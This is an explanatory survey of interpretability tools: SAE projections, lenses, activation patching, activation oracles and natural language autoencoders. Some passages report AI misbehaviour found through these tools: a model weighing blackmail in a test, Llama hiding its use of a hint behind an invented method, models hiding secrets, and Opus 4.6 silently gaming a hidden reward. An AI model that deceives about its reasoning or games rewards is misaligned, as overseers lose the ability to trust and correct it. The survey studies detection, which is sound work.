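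Two of their four projections compare a feature with tokens, and two with the next layer's attention. Each head in an attention layer computes a query vector and a key vector at every position. A position attends most to the positions whose keys have the largest dot products with its query. In the table, $W_E$ is the matrix of token embeddings, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce one head's queries and keys.

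| Projection | Calculation for feature $i$ | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | $W_{enc}^{(i)}W_E^\top$ | Which tokens activate the feature |
| Output tokens | $\text{norm}(W_{dec}^{(i)})W_U$ | Which tokens the feature promotes |
| Attention query | $\text{norm}(W_{dec}^{(i)})W_Q$ | How the feature changes what its position attends to |
| Attention key | $\text{norm}(W_{dec}^{(i)})W_K$ | How the feature changes the attention its position receives |

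Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic, or token-coherent, if its ten top-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". When scored with the output projection, 24% of the features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B met these criteria, averaged over layers.

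These percentages depend on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each one at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way up the model. About half of the Gemma features pass with cutoffs at the 25th percentile, and about 10% pass with cutoffs at the 75th. Features whose tokens are related only in meaning, such as "king", "queen" and "throne", score poorly on the spelling test. A language model given only each feature's top five tokens matched about 91% of the classifications, but the researchers excluded borderline features, which passed some tests and failed others.

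The pattern across layers is more robust. In Gemma, the pass rate for both token projections is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so we would expect the two projections to give similar results. Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices, and its projections differ. The pass rate for the output projection is near zero in the early layers and exceeds 50% at the last, while the rate for the input projection starts high and becomes negligible after the first third. Early features in Llama mostly recognise tokens and late ones mostly predict them, so someone who looked only at promoted tokens would find almost nothing readable in the early layers.

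Liu and Deng tested whether the output projection predicts real effects by ablating up to 100 token-coherent features in each of 16 layers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ablated each feature on the text that activates it most, and paired it with a control feature that failed all three tests, had a decoder row of similar length and was active at the same position. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, ablating the token-coherent feature changed the score of its top token more than ablating the control did. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with at most 0.13 for the controls. If the other scores stay the same, a change of 0.8 roughly doubles or halves a token's odds.

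Part of this difference was built into the test, which measured the token that the first feature points to. But the model's predictions as a whole also changed much more. A more serious problem is that the researchers matched the lengths of the decoder rows but do not report matching how strongly the features were active. On the text that activates a feature most, that feature is probably stronger than another that happens to be active there, so ablating it would remove a larger vector. I therefore trust the direction of the result more than its size. The ablation also tests only what a feature writes, as Liu and Deng acknowledge, not which tokens activate it.

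### Features that direct attention

About three-quarters of Gemma's features fail the token tests, and some of them may do the kind of work that "copy from here" did in the three-token example. Liu and Deng predicted which features affect attention by calculating how strongly every feature, acting as a query, would attend to every other feature acting as a key:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

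Here $d_{head}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. For each query, they converted the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1, as a real attention head does. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten keys receive over 95% of its attention. A key hub is a feature that, in at least one head, receives on average over 25% of the attention from the ten queries that attend to it most.

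By these definitions, 54% of the features in Gemma-2-9B are query specialists and 6% are key hubs, compared with 10% and under 1% in Llama-3.1-8B. The simulation makes each feature compete with the entire dictionary, but only a small fraction of features are active on any real text. Llama's dictionary is twice as large, which may explain part of the difference. The counts in Gemma rise and fall every two layers, matching the model's layers, which alternate between attending to nearby text and attending to all of it. This suggests the method detects something about the model itself.

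The ablations from the previous section support both roles, but the evidence is stronger for query specialists. Ablating query specialists typically changed attention at least 43 times as much as ablating control features, compared with 9 to 37 times for key hubs. The controls had the same weakness as in the token experiment. The effects of key hubs were also small in absolute terms, typically about a thousandth of the attention from later positions, averaged over dozens of those positions.

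In most layers of Gemma, token-coherent features play a somewhat smaller part in attention than other features, though the two groups overlap heavily. In Llama's early layers they play a larger part, perhaps because recognising the incoming tokens requires a lot of attention. The four projections cover only the vocabulary and the next layer's attention, so they would miss a feature that mainly affects an MLP or attention several layers later.

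### Little room to invent, and little to express

These tools leave little room for invention. A lens computes its list of tokens from an activation and a fixed matrix, so anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same list, and no language model is involved that could make up a plausible detail. The results can still mislead, because a lens ranks some token first even when its input is noise, and a probe gives a probability even for texts unlike any it was trained on. The researchers who built the Jacobian lens report that they could not interpret its top tokens at some positions.

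Because these tools are simple, they can express very little. Linear tools miss information that takes a further nonlinear step to extract, such as the XOR of the raw inputs. Lenses are also limited to tokens in the model's vocabulary. When Claude was considering blackmail in a test scenario, the Jacobian lens showed the fragments "black" and "ext". The lens's developers added vectors for about 12,700 common words, which let them read "blackmail" directly, but the lens is still limited to a fixed list.

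A single token can also be ambiguous. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens gives "bug" a high score in Qwen3.5-2B, but "bug" could also mean an insect. *Sparse Readout Prism* resolves this by training an SAE on the unembedding and splitting the token's score among the SAE's features. The largest contributions come from features about software defects. Neither the tokens nor these features show how concepts are related. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a model computing how many legs a spider has, or from one processing a text about eight spiders.

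## How can a language model be made to describe an activation?

A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, but a sentence could. Several methods therefore give the activation to a language model, called a verbaliser, and have it describe the activation in sentences. This works because a language model computes with vectors, and an activation from another run is also a vector. If the verbaliser is a copy of the target model, the activation has the right length, so researchers can put it where a token's vector would normally go. The methods differ mainly in how much they train the verbaliser to interpret the activation.

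### Patching an activation into a prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, mostly use no training at all. They run a model on a source prompt and save one activation. Then they run it on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "The capital of X is", and overwrite the activation at the placeholder with the saved one:

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

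Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the activation from layer $\ell$ and position $i$ of the first run, the starred letters give the layer and position in the second run, and $f$ is an optional transformation that usually changes nothing. The model then continues as if X were what the activation represents. For example, an activation from the word "France" should lead it to write "Paris". The logit lens is a special case in which the activation goes straight into the final layer.

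Changing the second prompt changes what the method extracts. To read the model's next-token prediction, Ghandeharioun and colleagues use a prompt that only repeats tokens, like "dog → dog; seven → seven; X". In all four models they tested, this recovered the model's final prediction more often than the logit lens or a version of the tuned lens did, from layer 10 upwards.

Another prompt shows how a model recognises a name. It lists three names, each with a short description, and ends with the placeholder. The researchers filled the placeholder with activations from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, an open model. Given activations from the first two layers, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. At layer 4 it described a title held by female sovereigns and queens consort, at layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and at layer 6 Diana herself.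 The activation at "Wales" seems to take in words from further back with each layer. A lens would have shown little of this, because lenses work worst in early layers.

The researchers also compared patching with linear probes on 12 kinds of fact, using activations from GPT-J. Patching did significantly better on six kinds and significantly worse on one. For the chief executives of companies, patching was right 47.8% of the time and the probe 5.0%. But the setup favoured patching, because the researchers counted it as right if the answer appeared within 20 tokens for at least one choice of layer to patch into, and for half of the kinds of fact the probe had fewer than 40 examples to learn from.

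A correct answer also does not show that the activation contained the chief executive's name. The activation may have represented only the company, and the later layers of the second run may have retrieved the name. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after patching can add information. However, the rest of the source prompt can influence the answer only through the patched activation, because the second run does not receive that text.

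In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed much the same method at about the same time. Their prompt has five placeholders where a user's message would be, followed by the start of a reply that introduces a summary of the message. They insert the activation at layer 3 of Llama 2 70B Chat and let the model finish the reply.

Longer replies bring a new difficulty. Once the model has written "Mount Everest", it may add "is a popular tourist attraction" only because such words often follow. Chen and colleagues therefore give each word $t_i$ of the reply a relevancy score:

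$$r_i = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

A word's score is its probability given the prompt $I$, the preceding words and the activation $h$, minus its probability without the activation. Suppose "Everest" has a probability of 0.6 with the activation and almost zero without it, while "attraction" has 0.5 either way. Their scores are about 0.6 and 0, which suggests that only "Everest" came from the activation. The score measures only the activation's influence, so a wrong word also gets a high score if inserting the activation made the model write it.

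Chen and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of events in a text-based game. The model had to choose between two states of an object, given the activation at the object's last mention. It was right 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, which was about as often as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. Smaller models did worse, largely because they did not follow the instruction. The 7B version gave an answer other than the two options in 27% of cases, compared with 4% for the 70B version.

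Untrained methods also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) averaged a small Qwen model's activations over a document and patched the result into another prompt. When that prompt asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. When it introduced a scientific abstract for the model to continue, the continuations carried some information about the topic, but 100 of the 500 collapsed into repetition.

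### Asking what a feature means

An SAE feature's decoder row also has as many entries as an activation, so researchers can insert it into a model and ask what the feature means without collecting texts that activate it. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) ask Gemma 2B 'What is the meaning of the word "X"?' and replace the activation at X with the decoder row, multiplied by a chosen scale.

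The quality of the explanation depends heavily on the scale. If the scale is too low, the model writes contradictory explanations, apparently because the signal is too weak to detect. If it is too high, the explanation becomes so general that it would fit almost any word. To choose among 32 explanations generated at different scales, Kharlapenko and colleagues combine two measurements. The first is how closely an activation at the end of the prompt matches the feature's direction, which indicates whether the signal reached that point. The second is how uncertain the model is about the first word of its explanation, which rises when the explanation becomes generic.

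They compared the results with input-side labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features, and read 100 pairs that a Llama model had judged to disagree. By a strict standard, only the self-explanation was right in 20 cases and only the label in 21. By a lenient standard, the figures were 33 and 9. A feature that activates most strongly on "compile" shows why the standard matters so much. The label correctly named the word, whereas Gemma explained what it means. The lenient result is also less impressive than it looks, because GPT-3.5 wrote the labels from only a few examples per feature.

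The method fails most clearly on features for spelling. For a feature that activates on words beginning with "Char", Gemma produced an explanation about gifts, presumably because "charity" begins with those letters. Asking it to repeat X instead of explaining it partly recovered the spelling. Reading both kinds of answer is an easy precaution, but the researcher still has to decide which describes the feature.

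Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, apply the idea to models that accept images. They feed a blank white image to the part of the model that processes pictures, steer it by adding an SAE feature's direction at every position, and ask the language model what it sees. To test the explanations for Gemma 3, they had an image generator draw what each one described. About 68% of the time, the drawing activated the feature more than a random photograph did. The figure was 79% for explanations based on the five photographs that most activated the feature, with heat maps marking the active areas. Combining photographs with steering raised it to 84%.

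Steering alone scores lower here, but it avoids a mistake that photographs can cause. If most pictures of branches also contain a bird, an explainer may label a feature for branches "bird perched on a branch". Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the two methods' scores differed most, which exaggerates the contrast. In Gemma, the explanations from heat maps described a background feature as an animal in 125 cases. Covering the inactive areas of each photograph reduced this to 23 cases, and steering produced none.

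### Training on questions and answers

A language model's ordinary training doesn't prepare it for a middle-layer activation that appears in place of a word. Training it on such inputs requires many activations paired with correct descriptions, and nobody has a list of what activations mean. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) gets around this by controlling the text that the activations come from.

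Each training example starts with a control prompt, such as an instruction to act like a pirate. Pan and colleagues run the target model on this prompt and a user's message, and save the activations. The example also includes a question about the model's behaviour, such as what tone the assistant will take, and the answer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, an existing proprietary language model writes the control prompts, questions and answers. Pan and colleagues then fine-tune a copy of the target model, called the decoder, to give those answers when it receives the activations and the question.

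The activations can come from the control prompt, from the user's message alone, or from the message and the reply. The second case is the hardest. If the instruction is about pirates and the message is about dinner plans, for example, the decoder can recover the instruction only from information that attention has carried from the control prompt to the message's tokens.

The training answers come from a model that knows the instruction but has not examined the activation, so the conference version of *LatentQA* calls the data "pseudo-labeled". If the target model ignored an instruction to act like a pirate, or represented it only weakly, training would still reward the decoder for reporting a pirate. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from the released code and trained decoder, and leaves it out of the comparison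 because a broken baseline would have made the paper's own method look better.

### Routing the answer through a list of concepts

A trained decoder gives an answer without showing which parts of the activation led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, make this easier to check by compressing each activation $a$ before the decoder receives it:

$$a' = W_{emb}\,\text{TopK}(W_{enc}a + b_{enc})$$

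The encoder measures how strongly the activation expresses each of 32,768 learned concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest values and sets the rest to zero, and $W_{emb}$ turns the result back into a vector of the original length. The decoder receives this vector and a question. Because the encoder never receives the question, it has to learn concepts that help the decoder answer many different questions.

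Huang and colleagues first train the encoder and decoder on ordinary web text, which needs no written answers. They cut each passage into three segments of 16 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processes the first two, the encoder compresses its activations on the second, and the decoder predicts the third. They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what the model assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married. For these questions, they use only conversations in which the model's own replies to several questions fit the supposed assumption, which is better evidence for an answer than the instruction alone.

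In one test, the researchers asked Llama for very large prime numbers and gave it the answers as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a clever way of calculating primes. Decoders that received Llama's activations revealed the hint far more often than Llama did, and the decoder that didn't compress the activations into a list of concepts did best. However, the hint was in the user's message, so a decoder could have passed by recovering the message from the activations, without detecting that Llama was using the hint.

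The concepts can help check a surprising answer. Llama cites safety when it refuses requests for bomb-making instructions, but when the researchers asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentions legal contexts. Huang and colleagues treat this as independent corroboration, but it is weak because the same label also covers full stops and references to future events, and because the decoder's answer depends on the same concepts.

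Their other case is stronger. When Llama ranked 9.11 above 9.9, about 30% of the decoder's answers mentioned times and dates, and date concepts were among the most active over 90% of the time. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects this error. That experiment shows that dates play a causal role, which neither the decoder nor its concepts could have established.

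### How an activation oracle works

Most of these decoders were specialised, but Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, set out to train a verbaliser that can answer almost any question about an activation. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt names the layer the activations came from, contains one placeholder for each activation, and ends with a question. For three activations, the prompt might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where the first three question marks are the placeholders.

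After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activations to the vectors at the placeholders:

$$h' = h + \|h\|\cdot\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $h$ is the oracle's own vector at a placeholder, $v$ is the activation to be explained, and the double bars denote a vector's length. The rule rescales $v$ to the length of $h$, then adds it to $h$. For example, if $h = (3, 4)$, its length is 5, so $v = (0, 20)$ shrinks to $(0, 5)$ and the sum is $(3, 9)$.

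This removes the need to search for a scale, which caused a lot of trouble with SAE features. It also removes the activation's length from the oracle's input, so an activation of $(0, 2)$ would give the same sum. Karvonen and colleagues added the activation because replacing $h$, as LatentQA does, made the vectors at the placeholders grow during training, by a factor of 100,000 at the layer they wanted to use.

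They trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

| Training data | Examples | What the oracle has to do | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 64,000 | Answer questions about the instructions behind a conversation | A model that has the instructions |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive | Seven existing labelled datasets |
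| Context prediction | 600,000 | Write the tokens that came just before or after the activations | The text itself |

The first kind is Pan and colleagues' data. The third needs no labels, so researchers can produce as much as they like. If the target model has processed "She walked to", the oracle might receive only the activation at "to" and have to write "school today". The oracle isn't shown the words, which would make the task easier, so it has to rely on the activation.

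The researchers took activations from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way up the target model. For the open models, they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. Training took about 10 hours on a single H100, a standard data-centre chip, for Qwen3-8B, and 90 chip-hours on the newer H200 for Llama 3.3 70B. Using an oracle takes more compute than using a probe, because it has to generate a whole answer. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a post about the same research, describes the context-prediction task as playing the role that text prediction plays in training a language model.

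### Models with a secret

Questions about the input text are a poor test of an oracle. An activation often contains enough information to recover part of the text that produced it, so the oracle could reconstruct that part and answer from it. We would then learn little about how the target model interpreted the text. A better test is to ask about something that the target model represents but the text does not contain.

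Fine-tuning can create such information. For a task called Taboo, Cywiński and colleagues had fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to help users guess a secret word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. Karvonen and colleagues asked a fine-tuned model for the secret word, and it gave a harmless reply. They then passed the activations from their request to the oracle and asked it for the word. The word was in neither the request nor the reply. The oracle could not have learned it in training either, because it is a copy of the original model and was trained without activations from the fine-tuned ones.

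The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In a second task, the fine-tuned model had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it, and the oracle named the gender correctly 97% of the time. In a third task, a version of Llama 3.3 70B followed instructions that appeared in its prompt only in base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method.

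Prompting did better than the oracle on the encoded instructions. In the comments on *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen suggests that this is because the model had learned to follow such instructions only about half the time, so its activations may often have lacked the decoded text. But it had also learned to decode base64, and a suitable prompt could make it do so in its reply. The oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four tasks, counting the comparison of models described below. They used a single question, while the earlier methods used up to four steps tuned to each task.

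Still, at 21%, the oracle named the wrong word about four times in five, with no indication of which answers to trust. Its accuracy also depends on which tokens the activations come from. An oracle trained only on the system-prompt data scored 4.4% on Taboo when given activations from the whole prompt, and 21.6% when given only the activation at the start of the assistant's reply. That difference is as large as the one between the full oracle and the best earlier method. A researcher who did not already know the secret word could not have tested which position works best.

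### Explaining the difference between two models

The fourth task is to identify what fine-tuning has changed in a model. Karvonen and colleagues trained versions of two models on risky financial advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports or bad medical advice, mixed with ordinary conversations. They gave the original and the fine-tuned model the same harmless prompt, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and subtracted one model's activations from the other's. This should largely cancel out what both models represent about the joke.

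The oracle was never trained on differences of this kind, but when asked what was happening in the text, it could identify the financial advice that one model had been fine-tuned on. A GPT-5 agent read ten of the oracle's descriptions, formed a hypothesis about the fine-tuning, and in some runs also questioned both models. Another model graded the hypothesis from 1 to 5. The oracle averaged about 2, the same as a specialised method whose developers had tuned its strength over roughly 100 runs.

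A score of 2 means that the agent identified the topic but didn't notice that the advice was bad. Higher scores were hard to reach because only one of the six fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions at any appreciable rate. The result therefore supports the claim that oracles can detect the subject of fine-tuning, but gives much less support to the research announcement's stronger claim that they uncover misaligned goals.

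The injection rule gives every difference the same length, so the oracle needs no adjustment even if fine-tuning has barely changed the activations. But this also scales up negligible differences, so the oracle will describe them as readily as important ones.

In a further test, the models had been fine-tuned on invented facts about 100 fictional people. The prompt gave only a person's name, and the oracle had to supply a fact such as the person's favourite food. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) had used an earlier version of this test to question whether verbalisers read anything from an activation that is not already in the prompt. For the open models, the oracle's accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with all three kinds of training data. The fine-tuned models gave the right fact over 80% of the time when asked directly, but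 did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so their knowledge may not have been in a form that the oracle could use.

### What the training data contributes

Karvonen and colleagues tested what each kind of training data contributed by comparing an untrained copy of the model with oracles trained on the system-prompt data alone, on the system-prompt and classification data, and on all three kinds. Training on all three gave the best result in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. Even the oracle trained only on system-prompt data matched the best earlier internal methods on all three secret-keeping tasks. But those results were sensitive to the learning rate, and on the gender task accuracy fell from 91% with the best rate to 65% with the next best.

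Adding a dataset increases both the variety and the amount of data. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained two Qwen3-8B oracles on 400,000 examples each, one with context prediction and one without. The oracle trained with context prediction did better on most tests, although 60% of its examples were plain text prediction, with no questions about meaning. Training on the full million examples improved the results further, so variety and quantity both seem to help, at least for this model.

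The researchers also trained the oracle on 180,000 yes-or-no questions about SAE features, using automatic labels to build the questions. The oracle became much better at describing those features, but it hardly improved on the secret-keeping tasks and sometimes did slightly worse on them.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) shows a similar trade-off with a more recent oracle. It measured how well oracles detect five kinds of behaviour, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Replacing an existing set of training data with a new one raised the score for reward hacking, in which a model games its objective, from 0.808 to 0.950. It lowered the other four scores, and the average fell from 0.849 to 0.817.

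### Oracles in practice

The first users had mixed results outside the benchmarks. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested released oracles on 33 varied transcripts and judged 49.4% of the responses too generic to be useful. When asked what a model was uncertain about, an oracle often replied that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which would fit most mathematics problems. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, reports better results on tasks closer to the training data, such as detecting slight steering before it affected the text, and describes the faults as fixable.

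Karvonen and colleagues note that an oracle's training does not reward it for expressing uncertainty, so it usually gives an answer even when it has little evidence. An oracle may also make inferences that the target model did not. Suppose the target model represents several details about a user but not that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess nationalities could infer this from the details and report it as the target model's belief. A linear probe is less likely to do this because it can compute so little. Huang and colleagues' list of concepts would show which details the decoder received, but not whether the decoder or the target model drew the conclusion.

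*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) first tried training oracles on narrow tasks. These oracles fairly consistently matched the accuracy of linear probes but never significantly exceeded it, which is a good argument for using a probe when one already knows what to look for. Two changes to the data were more successful. The researchers used text that the target model had written itself, so that its activations were more likely to contain the answers, and avoided tasks that an oracle could solve by recovering the text. According to the abstract, the reductions in vagueness and invented details were modest but significant. The accompanying post also recommends injecting activations at twice the usual strength, because a language model's bias towards likely text can otherwise outweigh them.

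Further training can also damage an oracle in a way that is hard to notice from its answers. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes fine-tuned oracles that could not name a particular concept, although an ordinary oracle could still recover it from the activations. A linear probe could detect the concept in the failing oracle's middle layers, and ablating its middle-to-late layers restored its ability to name the concept. The failing oracles were usually confident, so a user would have had no warning.

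One way to limit vague or invented text is to compare an oracle's scores for fixed answers instead of having it write a description. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes that it is in evaluation or in deployment, and compares the oracle's scores for those two words as its next token. The results are averaged over both orders of the words, since oracles can be biased towards whichever option comes last. Used this way, the oracle is a probe that needs no new training for each question, but it loses the main advantage of a verbaliser, which is that it can mention something nobody thought to ask about.

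No dataset contains correct open-ended descriptions of activations, so a model has to learn to write them another way. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic's researchers present on the Transformer Circuits Thread, train the model by testing whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the description.

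## How do natural language autoencoders work, and what have they found?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser describes an activation in English, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from that description alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train the two together and reward descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, so they need only the original activation to score a description. As Šekrst and Geld put it, an English description replaces an SAE's learned dictionary.

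### From an activation to English and back

Both parts start as copies of the target model, which itself stays unchanged. The verbaliser's prompt asks for four or five short snippets describing a vector, and the activation, rescaled to a fixed length, replaces the embedding of a special token in that prompt. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns its own activation at the last token into the reconstruction. Training minimises the average squared error:

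$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is the activation scaled to length 1, $z$ is the verbaliser's description of it, and $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction. The formula does not require the description to be readable or true.

An untrained copy of the target model produces nonsense when given an activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points, save the target model's activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 write a summary listing the features of the passage that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. For a passage on Korean history that breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", the summary includes the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. They then train the verbaliser to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce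 the activation from the summary.

Opus 4.5 sees the text but not the activation, so its summaries, like LatentQA's training answers, are guesses about the target model's processing. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The summaries are short paragraphs with topic headings, and this style persists through the rest of training.

After the warm start, the NLA no longer needs the summaries. At each step, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each. Suppose the activation is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and two descriptions lead to the reconstructions $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, with squared errors of 0.4 and 0.8. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, adjusting its weights so that both outputs move closer to $(0.6, 0.8)$.

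The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning instead, with the negative of the error as its reward. This is because it affects the error only through its choice of words, and a word can't change by a small amount. The two descriptions have rewards of −0.4 and −0.8, an average of −0.6, so training makes the first description more likely and the second less likely.

In principle, the two models could develop a code that people can't read. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To discourage this, the researchers subtract a penalty from the reward based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Šekrst and Geld explain that the penalty compares the verbaliser's current next-token probabilities with those it had after the warm start. Departing from the original style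 therefore increases the reward only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. The quality of the writing still declines steadily during training.

### Fraction of variance explained

An error of 0.4 means little without knowing how much activations differ from one another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \bar{h}\|^2\right]}$$

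The denominator is the error from ignoring the descriptions and always guessing the mean activation, $\bar{h}$. In a dataset with two activations, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the mean is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and each activation has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.325, the FVE is $1 - 0.325/0.5 = 0.35$. If training reduces the error to 0.15, the FVE rises to 0.7. The FVE is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the mean.

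These values are typical of real NLAs, which reach 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. The model card *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av* gives 0.752 for one of the NLAs released for open models. Each doubling of the number of training steps adds about the same amount.

The descriptions also became more informative during training, as measured by five tests where the researchers knew what an activation should contain. Some gains were small, such as the rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one classification test for the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA. FVE is a poor way to compare NLAs for different models, since the Opus NLA had a lower FVE than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models but did best on four of the five tests.

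### An independent version

Chalnev independently developed much the same method in *Cycle-consistent activation oracles*. Roger and Greenblatt had proposed something similar, called Consistency Lens, in 2023. Chalnev's verbaliser and reconstructor are fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B. Chalnev warm-starts the verbaliser on the kind of data used to train activation oracles, rather than on summaries.

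To test whether the descriptions were specific, Chalnev generated one for each of 1,000 activations, turned it back into an activation and looked for the closest match among the originals. The closest match was the correct one 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing, and the correct one was among the five closest 99.1% of the time. Chalnev notes that this mostly confirms that the round trip works, since a description that just repeated the input text would also pass.

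The descriptions still lost a lot of information. Given a word problem where Alice gives apples to Bob, the verbaliser described Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev also had GPT-5 answer yes-or-no questions from the descriptions and compared its accuracy with that of linear probes on the same activations. The probes were more accurate on all six tasks. On whether a text is positive, for example, they scored 88.5% and GPT-5 scored 72.5%. On identifying a text's language, GPT-5 did no better than chance from the descriptions until Chalnev added multilingual training text. For calculations such as 4 × 7, a probe found the first digit of a two-digit answer every time, but none of 50 descriptions gave the full answer.

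### Changing a rhyme by editing a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and used other methods to check what the descriptions suggested. In their simplest case, the model writes the second line of a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Earlier research had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku already considers rhymes such as "rabbit" at the end of that first line. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 does too, since they repeatedly mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

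The reconstructor makes it possible to test such a description. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and steered the model with the difference:

$$\Delta = \text{AR}(z_{\text{edit}}) - \text{AR}(z_{\text{orig}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\|h\|\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

Errors that both reconstructions share cancel out in $\Delta$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. When the intervention was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The intervention worked about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

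Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change Opus's rhyme. It consistently changed the rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where earlier researchers had located the planning. So the description at the line break had some connection to what the model wrote next, though a loose one in Opus. The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made the model more likely to write about mice.

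A second experiment avoids this weakness. The user asked for a random odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt gave a reward for even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the code, it always gave an odd one. The NLA's descriptions did mention the reward, along with a suspicion that this might be an alignment test. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token at the end of the code, then steered with the resulting vector at that token only. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

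The edit didn't supply the new answer, so it probably changed something that the model uses to choose between odd and even. But a random vector is a weak control. A vector for "penalty" made from an unrelated text would have shown whether the effect depended on how the model represents even numbers or on any hint of punishment. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

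### Replies in Russian and an ignored calculator

The NLA was more useful when nobody knew what to look for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker writing in English. To test whether "vodka" had triggered the Russian reply, the researchers changed it to "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian.

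In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model switched to it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some fine-tuning examples into English but left the replies in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. This is good evidence for their explanation, because the descriptions had led them to a specific prediction that could easily have been wrong.

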